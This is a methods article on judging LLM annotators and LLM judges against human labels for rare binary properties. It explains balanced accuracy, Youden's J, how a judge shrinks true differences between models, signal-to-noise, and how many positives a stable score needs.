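# Balanced accuracy for rare binary labels: judging LLM annotators when scores fall near 0.5

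## Scoring an LLM annotator against human labels

An LLM annotator is a large language model that a researcher uses to label items such as posts, interview answers or conversations. In the simplest case, the label is binary. The researcher writes a prompt such as "Is the following post offensive?", and the model returns a 1 or a 0 for each post. When the items are themselves the outputs of a language model, engineers usually call the annotator an LLM judge, but the scoring works the same way.

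*A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) points out that labelling by hand is costly, slow and inconsistent from one annotator to the next. These problems make LLM annotators attractive. In *Validating LLMs in social science*, Desai, Card and Jacobs (2026) reviewed 2,143 papers from eight leading social science journals and found 27 that used a language model as a measuring instrument, for 50 separate tasks. Of these tasks, 47 involved annotating or coding data, and most commonly the labels were used directly in the paper's main analysis.

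Errors in the labels therefore become errors in the findings. *Large Language Model Hacking* (Baumann, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) repeated 37 annotation tasks from 21 published studies with 18 models and tested 2,361 hypotheses on the resulting labels. The most capable models tested led to a wrong conclusion for about 31% of the hypotheses, and the small models for about half. Models have improved since, and better labelling lowered the risk of a wrong conclusion in the study's data, but even highly accurate models did not remove it.

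The usual way to check an LLM annotator is to have people label a sample of the same items and compare the results. The human labels then serve as reference labels, the standard against which the researcher scores the annotator, though they may contain mistakes too. Desai and colleagues found that researchers compared the annotator with a trusted set of labels in 39 of the 50 tasks, including 30 where the trusted labels came from people, and reported no check of any kind in 8. When researchers made a comparison, they mostly reported percent agreement or a correlation. Percent agreement is a poor choice when one of the two labels is rare, and the labels people care about most are often rare.

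### Why the interesting label is usually the rare one

Most people use chat services for ordinary purposes, so the conversations a safety team looks for are rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania and 0.05% contain indicators of suicidal thoughts or intent. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated system to rate 1.5 million conversations with the assistant Claude for, among other things, "reality distortion potential", the potential for a conversation to lead the user to form distorted beliefs. Roughly 1 conversation in 1,300 had the severe form, according to a summary by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. At that rate, a random sample of 1,000 conversations would contain an average of 0.77 severe cases (calculated here). All these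 estimates come from automated systems, so their reliability depends on how well those systems have been checked. OpenAI acknowledges that because these events are so rare, small differences in measurement can noticeably change the figures it reports.

Interview research also produces rare labels. A codebook, the list of themes that coders look for, divides the answers among many codes, some of which apply to only a few answers. An average over all codes can hide a failure on one of them. In *LLMs for Qualitative Data Analysis Fail on Security-specific Comments in Human Experiments* (2026), every model did very poorly on some codes, such as the one for unclear answers, even though this test used only comments on which the human annotators agreed.

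*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025), a paper on LLM judges, notes that reference sets for rare behaviours are typically imbalanced, because nobody knows the true labels while assembling the set and examples of the behaviour are hard to find. The sets are often small as well. Desai and colleagues mention a validation sample of 50 posts out of 68,000. If 2% of the posts had the property of interest, a sample of that size would contain one of them on average.

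### Four counts and the measures built on them

Suppose that people have labelled 1,000 items and found the property in 20 of them (the positives) but not in the other 980 (the negatives). An LLM annotator labels the same items and flags (answers "yes" to) 12 of the positives and 49 of the negatives, leaving 8 positives and 931 negatives unflagged. These four counts summarize the comparison. The example is invented, and all figures for it are calculated here.

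| | Annotator: yes | Annotator: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference label: yes | 12 true positives | 8 false negatives | 20 |
| Reference label: no | 49 false positives | 931 true negatives | 980 |
| Total | 61 | 939 | 1,000 |

The common measures are ratios of these counts, or simple combinations of such ratios.

| Measure | Definition | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Prevalence | share of items that are positive | 20 / 1,000 = 0.02 |
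| Flag rate | share of items that the annotator flags | 61 / 1,000 = 0.061 |
| Sensitivity, or recall | share of positives that the annotator flags | 12 / 20 = 0.60 |
| Specificity | share of negatives that the annotator leaves unflagged | 931 / 980 = 0.95 |
| Precision | share of flagged items that are positive | 12 / 61 = 0.197 |
| Balanced accuracy | mean of sensitivity and specificity | (0.60 + 0.95) / 2 = 0.775 |
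| Youden's J | sensitivity + specificity − 1 | 0.60 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.55 |

The false positive rate is one minus specificity, here 0.05, so J is also sensitivity minus the false positive rate, or 0.60 − 0.05 = 0.55. J equals twice the balanced accuracy minus one, so it ranges from −1 to 1 while balanced accuracy ranges from 0 to 1. Two annotators scored on the same data therefore always rank in the same order on both measures.

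Precision is low even though the annotator gets 95% of the negatives right, because there are so many negatives. It wrongly flags 5% of the 980 negatives, which is 49 items, and correctly flags only 12 positives. OpenAI compares this to screening for a disease that affects one person in 10,000, where even a highly accurate test may flag more healthy people than sick ones. The annotator also flags three times as many items as there are positives, so using its flag count to estimate how common the property is would give three times the true figure.

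### Why plain accuracy misleads

Plain accuracy is the share of all items on which the annotator and the reference agree. In the example, it is (12 + 931) / 1,000 = 0.943. An annotator that answers "no" to every item scores higher, a problem known as the accuracy paradox. It finds no positives but scores 0.98 because it agrees with the reference on all 980 negatives.

Meteorologists met this problem in 1884, when J. P. Finley of the US Army Signal Corps published the results of his experimental tornado forecasts. *The Finley Affair* (Murphy, 1996) pools them into one table of 2,803 forecasts. Tornadoes occurred in 51 cases, and Finley had predicted 28 of them. He also predicted 72 tornadoes that did not occur, so 96.6% of his forecasts were correct. Two months after Finley published, G. K. Gilbert pointed out that always predicting "no tornado" would have been correct 98.2% of the time. The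 prevalence of tornadoes was 1.8%, close to the 2% in the invented example, and Finley's balanced accuracy was 0.761 (calculated here).

Rare positive labels inflate agreement between people in the same way. In four of the social science studies covered by *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), fewer than 14% of the labels were positive. The human coders agreed with one another more than 85% of the time, but their Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance, was below 0.45.

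The arithmetic behind the paradox is short. Accuracy is an average of sensitivity and specificity weighted by prevalence, as Powers (2020) shows in *Evaluation*, a survey of such measures. For the running example:

accuracy = 0.02 × 0.60 + 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.943

Sensitivity has a weight of only 2% in accuracy, so an annotator that loses all of its sensitivity loses only 0.012 in accuracy, and a slightly higher specificity more than offsets that. Balanced accuracy gives sensitivity and specificity a weight of one half each. The annotator that always answers "no" then scores (0 + 1) / 2 = 0.5, well below the 0.775 of the annotator that finds 12 positives. This is a large part of why Collot and colleagues recommend balanced accuracy for choosing LLM judges. When the sample contains equal numbers of positives and negatives, accuracy and balanced accuracy are equal.

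Balanced accuracy weights the two classes equally, so when positives are rare, each positive item counts far more than each negative one. In a set of 1,000 items with 20 positives and 980 negatives, each positive that the annotator catches or misses changes the score by 0.025, while each negative changes it by about 0.0005. One positive therefore counts as much as 49 negatives, and the score depends mostly on how the annotator labels the 20 positives.

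The metric itself also originated with Finley's tornado forecasts. In November 1884 the philosopher C. S. Peirce published the formula now known as J in a two-page note in *Science*, *The numerical measure of the success of predictions*. Youden (1950), in *Index for rating diagnostic tests*, proposed it for medicine as a way to rate tests and to decide whether two of them really differ. In 2010 Kay Brodersen and colleagues argued for using balanced accuracy in machine learning and for reporting it with a distribution of plausible values rather than as a single number.

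Peirce derived J by imagining that an infallible forecaster makes some fraction of the predictions and that the rest are random. J is the infallible forecaster's fraction. Murphy reports that it is 0.523 for Finley, and in the running example it is 0.55. An annotator that always got 55% of the items right and flagged one in nine of the rest at random would flag 0.55 + 0.45 × 1/9 = 60% of the positives and 0.45 × 1/9 = 5% of the negatives, which are the rates in the table. This mixture of knowledge and guessing is only a way to interpret the score, and isn't meant to describe how a language model works.

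### Where 0.5 comes from

Now take the guessing alone. Let an annotator ignore the text and flag each item with some fixed probability f. The positives have no special status for such an annotator, so in expectation it flags a share f of them, and also a share f of the negatives. Powers puts it in terms of rates: a random classifier should flag real positives and real negatives equally often, relative to their numbers. It follows that

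expected sensitivity = f

expected specificity = 1 − f

expected balanced accuracy = (f + 1 − f) / 2 = 0.5

A blind annotator has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5 whether it flags almost nothing or almost everything, because the flag rate cancels when the two rates are averaged. This holds at a prevalence of 50% or 0.1%, because each rate is computed within its own class, provided the sample has at least one item of each. Plain accuracy has no fixed chance level. A blind annotator with the running example's flag rate of 6.1% has an expected accuracy of 0.921, barely below the real annotator's 0.943. If it flagged half of the items, its expected accuracy would drop to 0.5.

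The derivation assumes only that the annotator's flags are independent of the label, so it also applies to annotators that respond to the text. For example, a model that flags long posts has an expected balanced accuracy of 0.5 if length is unrelated to the property. An expected score below 0.5 would mean that the flags are negatively associated with the label, and reversing them would raise the expected score above 0.5.

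All of this holds for the expected score, which is the average over many samples, but the score on a single sample can differ. Only annotators that always answer "yes" or always answer "no" score exactly 0.5 every time. Suppose the blind annotator happens to flag 61 items, as the real one did. On average, between one and two of them would be positives. If three are positives, the balanced accuracy is 0.545, and if none are, it is 0.469. This difference is due to chance, since the annotator is guessing in both cases. The spread of such scores depends mainly on the number of positives in the sample.

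### Segments, configurations and a table of scores

Researchers usually also compute a separate score for each segment of the data, such as a topic, source or language, to check whether the annotator works equally well on all of them. This makes sense for rare labels because prevalence can differ between segments. For example, Sharma and colleagues found that the potential for disempowerment was concentrated in conversations about relationships and lifestyle or about health, and was much less common in technical ones.

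They also want to know which configuration to use, meaning which combination of model, prompt and settings. The settings include the decoding parameters, which control how random the model's output is, and the rule that turns a free-text answer into a label. They also include how refusals are handled. Desai and colleagues describe one study that discarded items when a content filter blocked them and another that queried the model again until it produced a number. Small changes in such choices can alter the labels in ways that are hard to predict, which is a reason to compare several configurations.

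Put the two together and the result is a table. Suppose that the 1,000 items are conversations on four topics, 250 on each, and that configuration A is the annotator of the running example. Configuration B uses the same model with a reworded prompt. It also flags 12 of the 20 positives and 49 of the 980 negatives, though not all the same ones. (These figures too are invented, and the scores calculated here.)

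| Segment | Positives | Flagged by A | Flagged by B | Balanced accuracy, A | Balanced accuracy, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relationships | 11 | 8 | 7 | 0.822 | 0.772 |
| Health | 6 | 4 | 4 | 0.805 | 0.803 |
| Work | 2 | 0 | 1 | 0.482 | 0.734 |
| Programming | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.488 | 0.492 |
| All items | 20 | 12 | 12 | 0.775 | 0.775 |

Configurations A and B tie overall. On work conversations B seems far ahead, by 0.25, but nearly all of that gap comes from one conversation that B flagged and A did not. On programming conversations both score just under 0.5, the average score for random guessing, but sensitivity there is calculated from a single positive. A real study may have thirty segments and ten configurations, which makes 300 scores, many near 0.5 and some below it. A researcher reading such a table needs to know whether a score near 0.5 means that the annotator fails on that segment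 or that the segment has too few positives to tell, and whether the best score in a row reflects a better configuration or chance.

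## Why balanced accuracy is recommended for choosing an annotator

Ranking configurations by balanced accuracy makes sense only if a higher score means a more useful annotator. Collot and colleagues make the strongest case that it does, in a paper published in March 2026 in the industry track of EACL, a computational linguistics conference. They consider a team that gives several language models the same prompts and has an LLM judge mark whether each response shows some behaviour, such as a safety violation, a needless refusal or success at a task. The team compares how often each model shows the behaviour to help decide which model to release, so it wants a judge that detects real differences between models. To choose one, it scores the candidate judges on a "golden set", a sample of responses with reference labels.

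### Three criteria for the metric

Sensitivity and specificity together describe a judge well, but they don't determine which judge to use when one has higher sensitivity and another has higher specificity. Collot and colleagues therefore want a single number to rank judges by, and they set three criteria for it.

The first is independence of prevalence, meaning that the score should not change when the share of positives in the golden set changes. That share often depends more on how somebody collected the set than on how common the behaviour is. The annotator from the running example has a balanced accuracy of 0.775 on any mix of positives and negatives. But its precision rises from 0.197 when 2% of the items are positive to 0.923 when half are (calculated here), and its F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, rises from 0.296 to 0.727.

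The next requirement is label symmetry, which means the score should be the same whether a team calls violating responses or safe responses positive. Balanced accuracy meets it because swapping the labels only exchanges sensitivity and specificity, which leaves their mean unchanged. F1 is not symmetric, and swapping the labels in the running example would raise it from 0.296 to 0.970 (calculated here). Macro-F1, the mean of these two F1 scores, is symmetric but still depends on prevalence.

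Lastly, the metric should treat the two classes equally, since missed positives and false positives both distort the measured rate of a behaviour. F1 leaves out true negatives, and accuracy gives little weight to the rarer class. Equal weighting is still a choice, however. *From blue November to broader diagnosis*, an article on Youden's J in medical testing, describes deciding which error matters more as a clinical decision, not a statistical one. Collot and colleagues likewise accept that a safety team may care most about catching violations.

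Opitz (2024), in *A Closer Look at Classification Evaluation Metrics*, reached a similar view by comparing metrics on five properties that researchers seem to want for imbalanced data, including prevalence independence and a known score for guessing. Macro recall, which for two classes is balanced accuracy, has all five. Accuracy has only one, which is that a correct label never lowers the score and a wrong one never raises it. Macro-F1 lacks prevalence independence. Opitz also describes balanced accuracy as the chance that the annotator correctly labels an item drawn by picking one of the two classes at random, then an item from that class at random.

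Collot and colleagues' three criteria narrow the choice but don't settle it, because the geometric mean of sensitivity and specificity also satisfies them. Their argument for the plain average is based on how a judge affects the measured difference between two models.

### How a judge shrinks a real difference

Let x be the true prevalence of a behaviour in one model's responses. The judge's flag rate y, which the team reads as the measured prevalence, adds up the positives it catches and the negatives it wrongly flags:

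y = sensitivity × x + false positive rate × (1 − x)

Collecting the terms that contain x gives

y = false positive rate + (sensitivity − false positive rate) × x

The expression in brackets is Youden's J. Now let the same judge label the responses of two models with true prevalences x₁ and x₂. The false positive rate adds the same amount to both measured rates, so it cancels when one is subtracted from the other:

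y₂ − y₁ = J × (x₂ − x₁)

The judge multiplies every true difference between models by J. A perfect judge has a J of 1 and leaves the difference unchanged. A judge that guesses has a J of 0, so its measured rates are the same for all models, and a judge with a negative J reverses their order. Balanced accuracy ranks judges in the same order as J, so the judge with the highest balanced accuracy also shrinks differences least. The geometric mean doesn't determine the measured difference in this way.

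A judge with the error rates of the running example has a J of 0.55. If two models show a behaviour in 2% and 4% of their responses, this judge flags 6.1% of the first model's responses and 7.2% of the second's (calculated here). The true gap of 2 percentage points shrinks to 1.1 points, consistent with the formula. The relative difference shrinks more. The behaviour is twice as common in the second model, but the flag rate is only 18% higher, because false positives make up most of both rates.

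If a team knows the judge's sensitivity and specificity, it can solve the equation for x to correct the measured prevalence. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025) recommend this correction in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*. Their formula divides by J, which restores a difference to its full size on average but also enlarges the random error by the same factor.

### Two cases and a simulation

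Collot and colleagues illustrate the choice with two pairs of judges from their own work, one for detecting safety violations and one for checking the format of responses. They give the counts, although the data are proprietary. Each golden set has 1,000 items, with 83 positives in case 1 and 200 in case 2.

| | Case 1, judge A | Case 1, judge B | Case 2, judge A | Case 2, judge B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
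| True positives | 63 | 47 | 50 | 40 |
| False positives | 133 | 69 | 20 | 0 |
| True negatives | 784 | 848 | 780 | 800 |
| False negatives | 20 | 36 | 150 | 160 |
| Sensitivity | 0.76 | 0.57 | 0.25 | 0.20 |
| Specificity | 0.85 | 0.92 | 0.975 | 1.00 |
| Accuracy | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| F1 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.37 | 0.33 |
| Macro-F1 | 0.68 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.62 |
| Balanced accuracy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
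| Youden's J | 0.61 | 0.49 | 0.225 | 0.20 |

In case 1, judge A catches 16 more of the 83 violations than judge B but wrongly flags 64 more of the harmless responses. B has higher accuracy, F1 and macro-F1, while A has higher balanced accuracy. In case 2, judge B produces no false positives but misses four out of five positives. Judge A flags slightly more readily and has higher balanced accuracy, and B is higher only on accuracy.

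Collot and colleagues conclude that A is the better judge in both cases and that the other metrics would have led a team to choose the wrong one. But they call A better because it has the higher J, and nobody tested which judge was better at telling models apart. The cases therefore show that the metrics disagree, but not which metric picks the better judge.

Their simulation is a better test because it let them observe how well each judge ranked the models. In each of 100,000 scenarios, they drew five models with true prevalences between 1% and 50%, and three judges whose sensitivity and false positive rate were random numbers between 0 and 1. Each judge labelled a batch of simulated responses from every model and ranked the models by flag rate. The best judge was the one that put the most pairs of models in the right order. Separately, they scored all three judges on a simulated golden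 set and noted which judge each metric would have selected.

Balanced accuracy picked the best judge in 75.2% of the scenarios, compared with 70.7% for macro-F1, 67.5% for accuracy and 61.7% for F1. Choosing by balanced accuracy also led to a smaller loss when it missed the best judge. On average, the judge it picked ordered 3.3% fewer of the model pairs correctly than the best judge did, compared with 6.7% fewer for the judge picked by accuracy. Five models form ten pairs, so the loss is about one pair in every three scenarios for balanced accuracy and two pairs in every three scenarios for accuracy (calculated here).

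The paper gives inconsistent sample sizes for these figures. Its main text reports 200 responses per model and 800 labelled examples in the golden set, while its appendix reports 2,000 of each for the same table, so it is hard to say how large a golden set a team would need to match these results.

A larger concern is that the simulation draws each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate as independent random numbers between 0 and 1. Half of all judges are therefore worse than guessing, and seven scenarios in eight contain at least one such judge (calculated here). Real candidates are usually all better than chance and often close to one another, like the pairs in the two cases. Some of the success of balanced accuracy may come from rejecting judges that no team would have considered, and the simulation doesn't show how much.

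Collot and colleagues also varied how rare positives were in the golden set. In the rarest setting, 0.5% to 5% of the labelled examples were positive. Balanced accuracy still had the smallest loss, only slightly larger than with a balanced golden set, whereas the loss for accuracy more than doubled and became the largest of the four. In another experiment, they varied the size of the golden set from 25 to 51,000 examples. Balanced accuracy performed best at every size, and adding labels beyond 1,000 to 2,000 examples helped little for any metric.

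These results support balanced accuracy, but they don't cover small segments, which may have only one or two positives. With 2,000 labelled examples, even the rarest setting has between 10 and 100 positives on average (calculated here). The experiment on rarity also varied only the golden set. The models being compared still showed the behaviour in 1% to 50% of their responses, about 25% on average. The experiment therefore tests whether a team can choose a judge well using a golden set with few positives, but not which judge is best when the behaviour is rare in every model.

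### Signal and noise

The answer to that question depends as much on the chance variation in the flag rates as on the difference between them. With unlimited responses from each model, any judge with a positive J would rank the models correctly. A low J is a problem because a team has a limited number of responses, so chance variation can hide a small difference.

Suppose that the judge labels n responses from each of two models with similar prevalence. The flag rate of each model then has a standard error, its typical chance variation from sample to sample, of √(y(1 − y)/n). The standard error of the difference between the two rates is √2 times as large. Dividing the expected difference by its standard error gives

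signal-to-noise ratio = J / √(y(1 − y)) × (x₂ − x₁) × √(n/2)

Only the first factor, J/√(y(1 − y)), depends on the judge, and a higher value makes differences easier to detect. Lee and Zeng's variance for a corrected prevalence contains the same two quantities, as y(1 − y)/n divided by J², plus terms for uncertainty in the judge's error rates. On a single data set, the factor ranks judges in the same order as the Matthews correlation coefficient, which follows from a formula in *The Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC) is more reliable than balanced accuracy* (Chicco, Tötsch and Jurman, 2021).

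In case 1, judge A flags 19.6% of the responses and judge B 11.6%. Both rates depend on prevalence, so the comparison can be repeated for rarer and commoner behaviour by putting another x into the measured-prevalence equation. (All values of the factor are calculated here, from the counts in the two cases.)

| True prevalence | Judge A, case 1 | Judge B, case 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.71 | 1.81 |
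| 8.3%, as in the golden set | 1.55 | 1.53 |
| 50% | 1.23 | 1.05 |

At the golden set's prevalence, the two judges are almost equally good at detecting a difference between models, although their balanced accuracies differ by 0.06. Judge A's flag rate reflects more of any true difference, but it also varies more by chance, and the two effects almost cancel. Below a prevalence of about 7%, judge B is better. At 1%, detecting the same difference takes about 11% more responses from each model with judge A than with judge B, while at 50% it takes about 38% more with judge B.

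False positives are the reason. When 1% of responses are violations, judge A flags 15.1% of all responses, and true violations account for only 0.8 percentage points of that. Nearly all the chance variation comes from harmless responses that the judge wrongly flags, and judge A flags almost twice as many of these as judge B. Balanced accuracy gives the difference between a 15% and an 8% false positive rate the same weight whether harmless responses make up half of the data or 99% of it.

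Case 2 is stronger evidence against the recommendation. Even at the case's own prevalence of 20%, judge B has the higher factor, 1.02 against 0.88 for judge A, despite its lower balanced accuracy. Judge A would have the higher factor only if the behaviour occurred in more than about 62% of responses. At a prevalence of 1%, the factor is 1.38 for judge A and 4.48 for judge B, so judge A would need about ten times as many responses. That last figure assumes that judge B's false positive rate is exactly zero. Finding no errors in 800 negatives can't establish this, but judge B would still be ahead if the rate were small.

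A clinical trial provides a check on this reasoning. In *Assessment of Natural Language Processing of Electronic Health Records*, Lee, Kross and colleagues (2023) planned to use a text classifier to measure the trial's outcome, which was whether a patient's notes recorded a discussion about the goals of care. With perfect measurement, the trial of 2,512 patients would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of 5.4 percentage points between its two groups. With a classifier that had 82.5% sensitivity and 89.2% specificity, the difference would have had to be 7.6 points for the trial to have the same chance of detecting it.

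The classifier's J is 0.717, and dividing 5.4 by 0.717 gives 7.5 (calculated here). J alone explains almost all the loss because the researchers expected the outcome in about a third of the patients, and at that prevalence the classifier's errors hardly change the chance variation. If the outcome had occurred in 2% of patients, the same classifier would have made the smallest detectable difference about 3.3 times as large as with perfect measurement, instead of 1.4 times (calculated here). In the end, the researchers had people check the passages that the classifier flagged, which removes false positives but misses some cases.

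*The effect of disease misclassification*, a study of how researchers define Gulf War illness, shows that a definition with a higher J can lose more statistical power. Two strict definitions missed 60% and 69% of the true cases but, on the study's assumptions, included no false ones, so their J was 0.40 and 0.31. They kept their power to detect an interaction between a gene and an exposure. Two looser definitions missed no cases, so their J equalled their specificity, 0.82 and 0.84, but they lost much of their power. The study compared sick people with healthy ones, not two language models, so it supports the point only by analogy.

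None of this affects the derivation. J is exactly the factor by which a judge shrinks a true difference, and it belongs in the signal-to-noise ratio. The argument against plain accuracy also still holds, because an annotator that always answers "no" can't detect any difference between models.

The judge that shrinks differences least isn't necessarily the best at detecting them. It is when the judges have similar flag rates, as configurations A and B did in the earlier example, but it may not be when one judge flags far more than another, especially for rare labels. Balanced accuracy doesn't depend on prevalence, so a team can use it to compare results from different golden sets. But which judge is best does depend on prevalence, and balanced accuracy can't reflect that. A team that expects a behaviour in about 1% of responses can put that figure into the measured-prevalence equation, together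 with each judge's sensitivity and false positive rate, and compare the factors directly.

### When error rates differ between models

Everything so far assumes that the judge makes errors at the same rates on every model's responses, which Collot and colleagues name as a limit of their analysis. If the false positive rate differs between two models, it no longer cancels when the team subtracts one model's measured rate from the other's. This can happen because LLM judges sometimes favour text from related models, and no metric computed on pooled responses will reveal this bias.

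Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, agrees that J is the right metric for choosing a judge, but found large violations of this assumption. Two models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions from the benchmark MMLU-Pro, and two LLM judges marked the answers as correct or incorrect. In biology, one judge had a J of 0.09 on Gemma's answers and 0.38 on Qwen's, and the other had 0.18 and 0.53. Gemma was more accurate than Qwen by 4.8 percentage points, but the judges' raw labels put it 12.7 and 11.5 points behind, with confidence intervals that excluded zero. Correcting both models' results with one shared set of error rates increased these false gaps to 33.0 and 21.8 points.

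On the mathematics questions, the values of J were closer together and the intervals for their difference included zero, but the raw labels still put Gemma about 4 points behind when the two models were practically tied. Fiedler recommends measuring J separately on each model's responses and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Fiedler considers a small difference necessary but not sufficient for a fair comparison.

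This problem is worse for rare labels than for correct answers, which are common. Take two models that both show a behaviour in 2% of their responses, and a judge with a sensitivity of 0.60 on both. If the judge's false positive rate is 5% on one model and 6% on the other, the flag rates are 6.1% and 7.1% (calculated here). That 1-point gap is almost as large as the 1.1-point gap in the earlier example, where the behaviour really was twice as common in one model. To find the cause, a team would have to tell a false positive rate of 5% from one of 6%. For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the 5% significance level, they would need about 8,000 labelled negatives from each model (calculated here).

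Collot and colleagues also advise teams to look at the four counts behind the score, since a judge with a higher balanced accuracy may have lower precision or more false positives. In case 1, a team that sends every flagged response to a human reviewer would pay for 80 more reviews with judge A than with judge B, and would find 16 more violations. The counts also show when only a few responses separate two judges. In case 2, judge A leads by 0.0125 in balanced accuracy, but it would have tied with judge B if it had missed five more of the 200 positives.

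## How many positives a stable score needs

A lead that depends on five positives, like judge A's in case 2, may disappear in a new sample. The standard error of balanced accuracy shows how much of such a lead could be due to chance.

### The standard error

If the positives are a random draw from all positives in the population, the number that the annotator flags follows a binomial distribution, and sensitivity has a variance of sens(1 − sens)/positives. In the same way, specificity has a variance of spec(1 − spec)/negatives. The two rates come from different items, so their chance errors are independent and their variances add up. Balanced accuracy is half the sum of the two rates, which halves the standard error:

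standard error = ½ √[sens(1 − sens)/positives + spec(1 − spec)/negatives]

For the running example, the two terms and the result are as follows. (The figures for it are calculated here, as before.)

positives: 0.60 × 0.40 / 20 = 0.01200

negatives: 0.95 × 0.05 / 980 = 0.00005

standard error = ½ √0.01205 = 0.055

A simple 95% interval around the score of 0.775 extends 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from about 0.67 to 0.88. With specificity at 0.95, the lower end would mean the annotator finds fewer than 40% of the positives, and the upper end would mean it finds more than 80%.

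The 20 positives account for 99.6% of the variance in balanced accuracy. Labelling ten times as many negatives would lower the standard error only from 0.0549 to 0.0548, while labelling 20 more positives would lower it to 0.039.

*Towards computational fluorescence microscopy* (2018), a study of machine learning on tumour images, reaches a similar result through a bound on how far balanced accuracy can stray from its expected value. By that bound, balanced accuracy is as precise as plain accuracy would be on

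4 × positives × negatives / (positives + negatives)

items. For the running example, this gives 78 items instead of 1,000. Adding negatives can never raise it above four times the number of positives, which is 80 here.

The standard error also assumes that the items are independent. Lovell, Capra and colleagues (2022), in *Never Mind the Metrics—What About the Uncertainty?*, give a medical example where this may fail because apparently normal cells come from the same patient as abnormal ones. Messages from one conversation raise the same problem for LLM annotators. If the 20 positives came from only five conversations, the annotator would probably get several of them right or wrong together, and the formula would understate the uncertainty.

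### From precision to sample size

The standard error is largest when sensitivity is 0.5, so that is a safe value for planning. If there are also enough negatives to ignore their contribution, the formula reduces to 0.25/√positives. (The table is calculated here.)

| Positives | Standard error | 95% interval | Effect of one positive | Random items needed at 1% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.112 | ±0.22 | 0.10 | 500 |
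| 10 | 0.079 | ±0.15 | 0.05 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 0.056 | ±0.11 | 0.025 | 2,000 |
| 50 | 0.035 | ±0.07 | 0.01 | 5,000 |
| 100 | 0.025 | ±0.05 | 0.005 | 10,000 |

With 10 positives, balanced accuracy moves by 0.05 whenever the annotator changes its label on one of them, which is enough to make two prompts look clearly different.

An interval of ±0.05 needs about 96 positives, since (1.96 × 0.25 / 0.05)² = 96. At 1% prevalence, a random sample would need about 9,600 items to include that many on average. At the rate of 1 in 1,300 that Sharma and colleagues found for severe reality distortion potential, it would need about 125,000 conversations (calculated here). An enriched sample can supply the positives with far less labelling.

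Researchers often plan a human check with the standard formula for a single proportion, which gives the total number of items to review rather than the number of positives. *IncompeBench* (2026), a benchmark for music search, used this formula to decide how many of a language model's labels people should review. For a margin of ±0.05, the formula gives 385 items. At 1% prevalence, a random sample of that size would contain about four positives, far too few for a stable balanced accuracy score.

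An error of 0.10 in sensitivity changes balanced accuracy by only 0.05, so 96 positives are enough to estimate balanced accuracy to within 0.05 but sensitivity only to within 0.10. Estimating sensitivity to within 0.05 takes 385 positives, about four times as many.

Splitting a sample into segments also splits its positives. In *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026), people checked an automated judge on 200 responses, but the paper acknowledges that most risk categories had too few examples for reliable separate estimates.

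An annotator with high sensitivity needs fewer positives. At a sensitivity of 0.9, about 35 would estimate balanced accuracy to within ±0.05, but a small pilot can't establish that sensitivity is that high. If an annotator flags 9 of 10 positives in a pilot, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.60 to 0.98 (calculated here). *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) notes that no method for deciding how many items people should review is widely adopted. It proposes a formula that uses a pilot estimate of how well the model's labels predict the human ones, and warns that if the pilot overestimates this, people will review too few items.

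Negatives still matter because precision depends on the false positive rate, which is hard to estimate from few negatives. If the running example had only 100 negatives instead of 980, the standard error of balanced accuracy would rise by just 0.001. But the standard error of the false positive rate would rise from 14% of the rate to 44% (calculated here). Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, give the example of a false positive rate of 0.1%. Even 10,000 negatives then yield only about 10 false positives, so a few more or fewer change the estimate considerably. They advise against discarding negatives that already have labels.

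### Where the simple interval fails

The simple interval uses the observed sensitivity as if it were the true sensitivity. This works badly with few positives, and worst when the annotator flags all of them or none. On the work conversations in the earlier table, configuration A flagged neither of the 2 positives and wrongly flagged 9 of the 248 negatives. Its observed sensitivity is 0, so the positives contribute 0 × 1 / 2 = 0 to the variance. The simple interval around its score of 0.482 runs from 0.470 to 0.494 (calculated here). Because this whole range is below 0.5, the annotator would seem to be proven worse than guessing after missing only two conversations.

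In *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) warn that confidence intervals based on the central limit theorem usually understate uncertainty badly when an evaluation has fewer than a few hundred items. For balanced accuracy on rare labels, that threshold applies to the number of positives, so a sample of 10,000 items can still be too small if few of them are positive.

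The bootstrap, a common alternative, doesn't solve the problem. It draws many new samples from the labelled items, with replacement, and takes the interval from the spread of their scores. If the annotator missed both positives in the original sample, sensitivity is 0 in every new sample that contains either of them. About 13% of the new samples (calculated here) would contain neither, which leaves sensitivity undefined.

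An interval's coverage is how often it contains the true value, which should be 95% for a 95% interval. André, Heitz and colleagues (2026), in *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis*, measured coverage in simulations based on 12 medical classification tasks with 19 models each. Bootstrap intervals for accuracy reached about 94% coverage with 50 items, while those for balanced accuracy needed about three times as many items to reach the same coverage. With 50 items, 23 combinations of model and task had unusually poor coverage for balanced accuracy, and 18 of these involved imbalanced data. For plain accuracy, Wilson's 1927 interval had close to 95% coverage even with 10 items, compared with 91% for the usual bootstrap.

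### Intervals for a difference of two proportions

Wilson's interval contains every true rate p that is compatible with the observed rate, judging each candidate by its own standard error. Its two limits are the solutions of

(p − observed rate)² = 1.96² × p(1 − p)/n

If an annotator flags 0 of 2 positives, the 95% Wilson interval for its sensitivity runs from 0 to 0.66. The annotator could therefore still find more than half of all positives.

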